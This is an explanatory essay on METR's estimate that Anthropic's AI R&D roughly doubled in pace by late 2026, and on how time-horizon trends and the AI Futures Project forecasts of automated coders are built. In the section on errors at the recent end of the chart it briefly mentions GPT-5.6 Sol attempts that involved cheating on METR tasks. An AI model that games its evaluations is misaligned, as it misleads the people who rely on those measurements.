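METR attempted a direct estimate for a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team studied Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, counts of code, spending on agents and internal surveys of uplift. The team also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

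KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence.

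Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders with the conclusions and only the weaker part of the argument for them.

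METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This is a judgement based on all the evidence. Its best-known component is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but other ways of analysing the scores give different answers:

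| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Range across METR's analyses of benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 |

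Infobae attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the addition of new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the estimate with other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, almost all of METR's variations still gave a factor of around two.

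Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 20 in a year when such a jump adds 6. The underlying rate is then 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than before doesn't fully answer Ord's argument, because compute can grow steadily on average and still increase in large steps from one model to the next.

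Models released after the jump make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. If Mythos brought only a one-off gain, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models were consistent with this but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Three more models from one company within a few months are useful evidence, but not enough to estimate the new rate precisely.

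The lower figure with other companies' models could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data. METR warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

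The index consists mostly of verifiable tasks, so progress on other work may have accelerated less. But the index could also miss real gains. METR points out that progress in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely but doesn't establish a doubling. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

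### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR doubts they explain why it lasted.

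Part of the public case for AI's role is that the acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weak evidence by itself, especially since METR thinks other causes played a large part at first.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold gain across all their work would require AI to help with more than 90% of it. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In interviews, staff said that AI mainly assists human researchers, with early signs of autonomous contributions.

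Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas in experiments, separate from the compute that trains the final models. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of this experimental compute. He calculates that accounting for this increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and says the result doesn't depend on Greenblatt's exact formula.

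The formula shows why the share is hard to determine. Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, making progress twice as fast. With only the additional labour, progress would be 1.46 times as fast, which suggests that AI accounts for 46% of the gain. With only the additional compute, it would be 1.37 times as fast, so taking AI away would remove 63% of the gain. And if the company bought the compute only because AI had made compute more useful, AI is indirectly responsible for the entire gain.

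Tadepalli's objection is stronger as an argument about policy than as a refutation of METR. If experiments need compute as much as they need ideas, regulators could slow a laboratory by limiting its research compute, even if AI supplied unlimited labour. He argues that his result favours such rules.

The question of cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

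The margin of error ran from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could show whether Anthropic was just below or just above two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a later filing, it said it had met the threshold, based on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models.

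## Extrapolating a capability trend

Anthropic based its claim to have met the threshold partly on what it expected from its next models, which makes the claim partly a forecast. Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a line on a chart. Someone might argue, for example, that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, that it will therefore reach a month of human work in the spring of 2027, and that AI will then be able to do a software engineer's job. The argument has four premises:

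- The measure tracks the ability, so a longer horizon on METR's tasks means more ability at software work in general.
- The past growth has a known shape, such as an exponential with a fixed doubling time.
- Whatever drove that growth will continue.
- A given value of the measure corresponds to the event of interest, so a one-month horizon is enough to do the engineer's job.

The time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty for an AI fairly well in software but poorly in some other fields, so the time horizon only partly tracks ability. When the horizon will reach a month depends on the shape and causes of its growth. What it takes to automate a job is a separate question.

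### Fitting a line to record-setting models

A chart of every model would mix the best systems with small, cheap ones that companies release for other reasons. METR's trend therefore follows the frontier. Of the 33 models with horizons on its first suite, METR counts 17 as state of the art. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The fitted values of a and b minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time is log(2)/b. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates a doubling time of 207 days this way, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

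METR computed the interval by resampling its data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR included. METR is more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a suite with too many easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon and moves the line up without changing its slope.

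The interval doesn't cover the choice of period, which affects the estimate more. On the suite of January 2026, the doubling time is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 95% interval for the period since 2023, from 107 to 161 days, excludes the 196-day figure. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, while doubling every three and a half months, the post's estimate for recent models, multiplies it by about 10. Over three years, the horizon would grow 36-fold at the slower rate and 1,000-fold at the faster one.

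Fitting the trend to a long period averages out noise in individual models, but the period then includes GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds and was trained with very different methods. A short period describes current methods but contains few models. If the analyst starts the line at 2024 because growth seemed to speed up then, part of the apparent speedup may be noise that influenced the choice of year.

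### When the horizon would reach one month

METR treats a month of work as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Since 167/12 is 13.9, and 2 to the power of 3.8 is also 13.9, the horizon has to double 3.8 times:

| Doubling time | Basis | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Rate given for METR's earlier chart in November 2026 | May 2027 |
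| 131 days | Models since 2023 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | February 2028 |

The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's report on METR's November update but describes the chart from before that update. The three figures in days predate a correction to METR's curve fitting that shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size to the newest horizons would lengthen the 131-day doubling time by about 5% and delay the date by less than a month.

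Uncertainty about the starting point has a larger effect. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the lower end gives November 2027 and the upper end gives July 2026. Starting instead from Claude Mythos, at about 16 hours in April 2026, moves the dates in the table by no more than about a month. The 16-hour estimate is also very uncertain, however.

Requiring a higher success rate delays the date further. According to Naam, Mythos had an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Reaching an 80% horizon of one month would therefore take two more doublings than reaching a 50% horizon of one month, which adds six to thirteen months at the rates in the table.

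All of these dates are earlier than most of METR's original range. In the later version of its first paper, METR projected that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Exponential, faster-than-exponential and S-shaped growth

The table assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. The doubling times would add up to ten times the first one, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date.

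The definition of a 50% horizon allows it to be infinite, because a system that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. Some people argue that the curve must therefore bend upwards eventually, since AI will one day do tasks that no human can. A commenter on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, accepts this but points out that we still don't know when the bend will happen, and that it is arguably more a fact about the measurement than about skill.

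Growth could also be S-shaped, with a ceiling. The horizon would then grow almost exponentially at first, with its growth rate falling in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, the growth rate at a 12-hour horizon would be only about 1% below its initial value.

The next table starts all the curves at 12 hours in February 2026 with an initial doubling time of 131 days (for the S-shaped curves, this is the doubling time far below the ceiling):

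| Curve | Horizon in February 2027 | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 83 hours | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 103 hours | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 77 hours | July 2027 | never |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 100 hours | 48 hours | never | never |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The choice among the first three curves barely affects the forecast date for a one-month horizon, but it determines the date for a one-year horizon.

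Measuring horizons more precisely is one way to tell the curves apart. After a year, the exponential and the faster curve differ by a factor of only 1.24, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 should help if the human times for them are accurate.

Analysts can also compare successive doubling times, which should stay equal for an exponential, shrink for a faster-than-exponential curve and grow for an S-shaped one. These differences emerge slowly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time falls by only 41% after five doublings, which is less than the drop METR gets by starting its trend in 2024 instead of 2019.

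Another possibility is that growth sped up only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% increase shortens a doubling time of seven months to five. If growth had continued to accelerate, the best score on the index would have risen faster each year, but after April 2024 it rose at a steady 14 points a year until September 2026. This fits two successive exponentials better than a growth rate that keeps rising.

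The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes METR's measured horizon as roughly 10^(k × score), where the score is a model's total on METR's tasks and k is a constant. If a line of models gained the same number of points every year, its horizon would grow exponentially. No score can exceed 100%, so this trend can continue only if METR keeps adding longer tasks.

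### Errors at the recent end of the chart

The newest models influence a forecast the most, but their horizons are the least certain because even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

An error in the estimate for the latest model can distort a forecast in two ways. If 11 record-setting models are spread evenly over three years, the true doubling time is 131 days, and METR's estimate for the last model is twice as long as it should be, the fitted doubling time falls only slightly, to 124 days. But a forecaster who starts from the last model also starts one doubling too high, which brings every predicted date forward by another 131 days. Starting from the fitted line instead avoids most of this second error, but it also reacts more slowly when growth speeds up.

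Scoring decisions can matter just as much. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, excluding attempts that involved cheating instead of counting them as failures lengthened the time horizon by 2.7 doublings. That equals almost a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

Selecting only record-setting models also biases the estimates upward, because a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high. If five equally able models were released together and their estimates had independent errors, typically of a factor of 1.5, the highest estimate would average about 1.6 times the true value. The real bias is probably smaller, because METR's models all attempt the same tasks and therefore mostly share the same errors. The bias still tends to make the trend too steep if the estimates become noisier over time, as METR's have.

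METR's chart also covers only public models, and METR may add them late. If companies always released models three months after finishing them, the chart would lag the laboratories by three months but still show the right doubling time. A changing delay distorts the slope. If the delay grew from two months to six over two years, the chart would show only 20 months of progress in 24, and a true doubling time of 131 days would look like 157.

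Adding unreleased models can fix this but may introduce the opposite error. The three internal models that raised Anthropic's estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 all date from the second half of 2026. METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. But an analyst whose internal models are mostly recent should date every model the same way, because dating the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training would make the recent part of the line too steep.

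Analysts can easily mistake a few recent models for a new trend. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes on 19 November. These two models alone gave a doubling time of eight months, which might have suggested that progress had slowed. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time measured from o3 fell to four and a half months. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 then had twice the horizon that GPT-5.2 had set two months earlier. Extending that pace would have predicted a one-month horizon in September 2026.

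Sometimes, however, recent models do reflect a change in the trend. METR found that chance alone would put a model as far above the long-run trend as o3 only 0.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because o3 was one of 12 frontier models, any of which could have attracted attention by standing out. If their deviations were independent, the chance that at least one would be that far above the trend is about 7%. Later models also stayed above the old trend, which is much stronger evidence of a change than o3 alone.

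### Reasons to expect slower growth

A capability trend continues only as long as its causes do, and one likely cause is the growth in computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch AI data showing that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Over the long run, the time horizon also doubled about every seven months.

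Companies cannot sustain this growth indefinitely, because each increase costs more than the last. If a company spending $100 billion a year multiplied its spending by 3.3 annually, it would be spending $3.6 trillion a year three years later. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but *METR Time Horizons* still forecasts that further growth at this pace would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, and that progress will slow if AI has not become generally capable by then.

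If horizons grew in step with computing power, halving the growth rate of computing power would double the doubling time of horizons. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6, a one-month horizon would then arrive in March 2030 instead of February 2028, the date the long-run rate gives. The link is uncertain. Staff, data and research knowledge grew over the same years, so the matching growth rates don't prove that computing power was responsible. Since 2024, horizons have also grown faster than computing power, which suggests that something else contributed.

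The main candidate is reinforcement learning. It used little computing power at first, so companies could expand it cheaply. Suppose it accounts for 1% of the cost of training a model. Making it ten times larger raises the total cost by 9%, and making it a hundred times larger roughly doubles it. Another tenfold increase makes training about 11 times as expensive as it was at the start. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total budget.

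*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It adds that Ord's explanation is different but has a similar implication. He thinks recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computation when they answer, which also becomes expensive, though Greenblatt disputes this.

A temporary acceleration leaves a lasting gain even if the old rate then returns. Two years of doubling every three and a half months produce about seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old rate. Models' horizons end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, roughly two years ahead of the old trend. The February 2028 date in the first table describes a return to the old rate after an acceleration, because it starts from Opus 4.6's high horizon and uses the long-run rate.

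Early in 2026 the 80% horizons seemed to support the idea of a one-off gain, but the apparent slowdown depended on where the series ended. A commenter on the same post saw stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. From o3's 20 minutes to the original estimate of 63 minutes for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled about every six months. Mythos then reached four hours, which shortened the average doubling time since o3 to about three months. Neither rate is precise, because the estimates come from different versions of METR's suite and method.

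No general slowdown was visible by late 2026. Epoch AI's index was still rising at its post-2024 rate in September, and METR found in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The prediction could still come true in 2027. The argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the exact year, but it holds only if companies find no other cheap source of improvement in the meantime.

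### Reasons to expect faster growth

AI could itself be such a source, by helping researchers build the next models. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Tom Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this feedback. People often call the feedback "recursive self-improvement", but some use the term for any contribution by AI to better AI, others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for fully autonomous research. The economists avoid the term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

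The answer depends on whether AI's help increases faster than the difficulty of further progress. A simple version of the argument is

next doubling time = last doubling time × difficulty / (inputs × help)

where each term on the right after the last doubling time is the factor by which it grew during the last doubling. Difficulty is the amount of research needed for a doubling, inputs are mainly people and computing power, and help is the factor by which AI raises the pace of research.

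As a rough guide, computing power that doubles every seven months grows by about 50% in four months, the horizon's recent doubling time. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon needs 50% more research than the one before. Without help from AI, the doubling time stays constant if research inputs also grow by 50% per doubling. If AI's help grows by 10% per doubling as well, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and the horizon grows faster than exponentially. But if inputs stop growing, each doubling takes 36% longer than the last, even with AI's help still growing by 10%.

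Cunningham and his co-authors divide the feedback into several such effects and consider the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain. They also discuss why an acceleration might not last. Research could run short of data, experiments or computing power, and AI might become good at research without improving as much at other things. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numerical estimates are a first draft, and they call them very loose.

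METR's assessment of Anthropic in November gives a first, indirect estimate of the uncertain link. If the pace doubled and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Over the same year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, or six doublings if the old doubling time was four months. A factor of 1.67 over six doublings is an increase of about 9% per doubling. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the increase is 5% per doubling.

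On these numbers, AI's help would speed up growth only while inputs kept growing at close to their recent rate. The calculation is crude because it assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025 and that each doubling needs 50% more research. Both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are in dispute. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis does not settle AI's contribution. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that agents working alone contributed little to hard research problems, at least with the models of mid-2026.

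METR looked for limits that might stop the acceleration. According to Infobae, it saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, but its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. One change of pace is far from enough to support that conclusion. A company that adopts a useful tool may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further, and its progress would follow a steeper exponential. If the feedback is self-sustaining, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate during 2027, even if its staff and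 computing power grow no faster than before.

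## Building a forecast for software engineering

To turn a trend line into a forecast about software engineering, a forecaster has to define what it means for AI to do the job, decide which value of the measure corresponds to that, and allow for what the measure leaves out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published such forecasts since April 2025 and revised them several times.

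### Automated and superhuman coders

The group's 2026 forecasts mostly concern the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything. Suppose a company's engineers and its AI together produce 100 units of software a month, the AI alone would produce 40, and the engineers alone would produce 30. This company has an automated coder, even though laying off the engineers would reduce its output by 60%.

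The original forecast used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines by speed and cost as well as ability. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 agents, which together would work as fast as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, but not choosing which experiment to run.

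These milestones cover all the coding a company does, including work in huge codebases and on requests nobody has written down clearly. A model could therefore score 100% on every public coding benchmark and still not be an automated coder.

### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method estimates when METR's 80% time horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It uses these inputs:

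| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
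| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work, timed with the best people and strong incentives. For an extended version of METR's suite, with METR's way of timing people, he set the requirement 20 times higher, at ten years, even though the job is made up of much shorter projects. The forecast therefore avoids Naam's main complaint about such charts, that they treat an hour on the benchmark as an hour of work at an AI company. Naam's ratios for OpenAI, between 15 and 33, are about the size of Lifland's factor of 20. But a fixed factor would not be enough if the gap between the benchmark and real work kept growing, as Naam believes it does.

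The forecasters also had to choose a growth curve. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. With the median doubling time, the horizon would reach the two requirements on these dates:

| Growth | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |
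| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | February 2031 | March 2039 |

This calculation leaves out the adjustments for cost, speed and internal models. It also leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research along the way, which the full model includes.

### Drawing the inputs at random

Nobody knows the right value for any of these inputs, so the forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each input at random from its distribution, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. Three imaginary runs could look like this:

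| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 1 month | 10 years | 100 years |
| First doubling | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Later doublings | same | 10% shorter each time | same |
| Cost and speed | +2 months | +4 months | +12 months |
| Internal lead | −1 month | −1 month | −2 months |
| Superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2028 | November 2035 |

The median forecast is the middle date from many runs. The 80% interval is the range that remains after removing the earliest and latest tenths of the dates. When Lifland updated his inputs in May 2025, this method gave a median of 2029 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

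The interval is lopsided because most of the inputs have lognormal distributions, in which a value below half the median is as likely as one above twice the median. A few runs combine several unfavourable draws and produce dates decades later. These runs make the median later but barely change the most likely year. This explains a common misunderstanding about the scenario's title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland adds, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

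Running the simulation more times makes the median more precise but doesn't improve the inputs. For instance, the probabilities for the three growth curves are the forecasters' own judgements, and the simulation only calculates what follows from them. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore adjusted the results by hand for factors outside their models, such as geopolitics. In April 2025, their overall medians after these adjustments were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

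### titotal's objection to the growth curve

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One of its main objections was to the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, regardless of its starting value.

On such a curve, the forecast date depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape and the first doubling time, and only slightly on the horizon METR measured for today's systems. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, with the same first doubling time, the horizon would reach 10 years only four months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 27 months.

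Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms in his reply but defended the idea that growth would accelerate. The original forecast gives two reasons to expect acceleration. People who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may require less additional skill than early ones. The measured doubling time had also fallen from seven months to three and a half, though the forecasters acknowledged that the shorter figure relied on few data points.

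The first reason makes it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but it doesn't show that this had begun by March 2025, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, rather than 2% or 20%. In 2026 the forecasters themselves counted the disagreement over this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasts that rely on time horizons. Lifland wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that he was glad he had not adopted the old model's median of December 2028, and that his own median of 2030 now looked more accurate.

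### From a saturated benchmark to a working engineer

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts with RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems that also supplies a few of METR's time-horizon tasks. They used five of its seven problems and defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. The median person scored 0.66 in that time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

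An agent that saturates RE-Bench can solve small, self-contained problems that a program scores. The forecasters listed what else the job requires and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each addition would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. These are the medians:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
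| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each row adds a requirement to the ones above it. To cross the second gap, for example, an agent must handle month-long tasks and modify more than 20,000 lines of code in files that contain over 500,000 lines. To cross the third, it must do the same with only a vague description of what the project should deliver.

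Adding the medians underestimates the median total, because any one gap could take far longer than expected. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months. Each has a median of 3, but if they are independent, the median of their total is 21 months, because there is a better than even chance that at least one takes 20. The simulation also assumes that if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too, which makes very early and very late dates more likely. It then speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

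This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's median moved to 2030 after his May update, with an 80% interval ending in 2095.

Listing the gaps shows where forecasters disagree. The FutureSearch forecasters thought agents would become able to handle long tasks sooner than Lifland expected, but would take three times as long as he expected to manage without tests and clear instructions. Evidence on this second gap was scarce. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much RE-Bench scores fall when an agent can't keep the best of several attempts, which is a very indirect measure of how well it would handle a vague request. They say they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than the ones for task length and cost. The second method is more complete than the first, but it relies even more on guesses.

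### The April 2026 revision

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when automated coders will arrive. The model treats ability as dependent on effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs and simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount. At first it estimated the amount needed from time horizons alone.

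AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now estimated that horizons were doubling faster, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

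That cut removes 1.6 doublings, since 2 to the power of 1.6 is about 3. At four months each, this brings the date forward by about six months. A simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's original 80% horizon of 63 minutes shows how the two changes combine:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| 1 year | February 2031 | September 2029 |

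The shorter doubling time makes more difference because it applies to each of the 11 or 12 remaining doublings. The dates are later than Kokotajlo's medians because the full model allows growth to accelerate. The dates also depend on the starting model. Starting from Claude Mythos, which had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026, would change the bottom right-hand cell to April 2029.

A forecaster who changes the requirement after seeing an impressive model is relying on his sense of how close it is to doing the job. That may be reasonable, but the revised date then reflects his judgement as well as METR's measurements.

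### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

By August the forecasters had found two other ways to set the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers.

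In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

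| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The requirement affects the date much less here than it does for time horizons. The requirement is 32 in the full model, which would delay the date by only four months. By contrast, the 80% interval for Lifland's required horizon in 2025 spanned almost 14 doublings, or more than four and a half years at four months per doubling.

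The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of the present level of uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second developer experiment, as a rough lower bound, since that experiment probably understated the speedup. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. This implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for the unusually large jump to Claude Mythos. If staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting level is too high.

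The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but a company can increase it without making its models better at coding, by raising its margins or moving chips from research to serving customers.

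All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and used the same model of future progress. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

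The August forecasts for an automated coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
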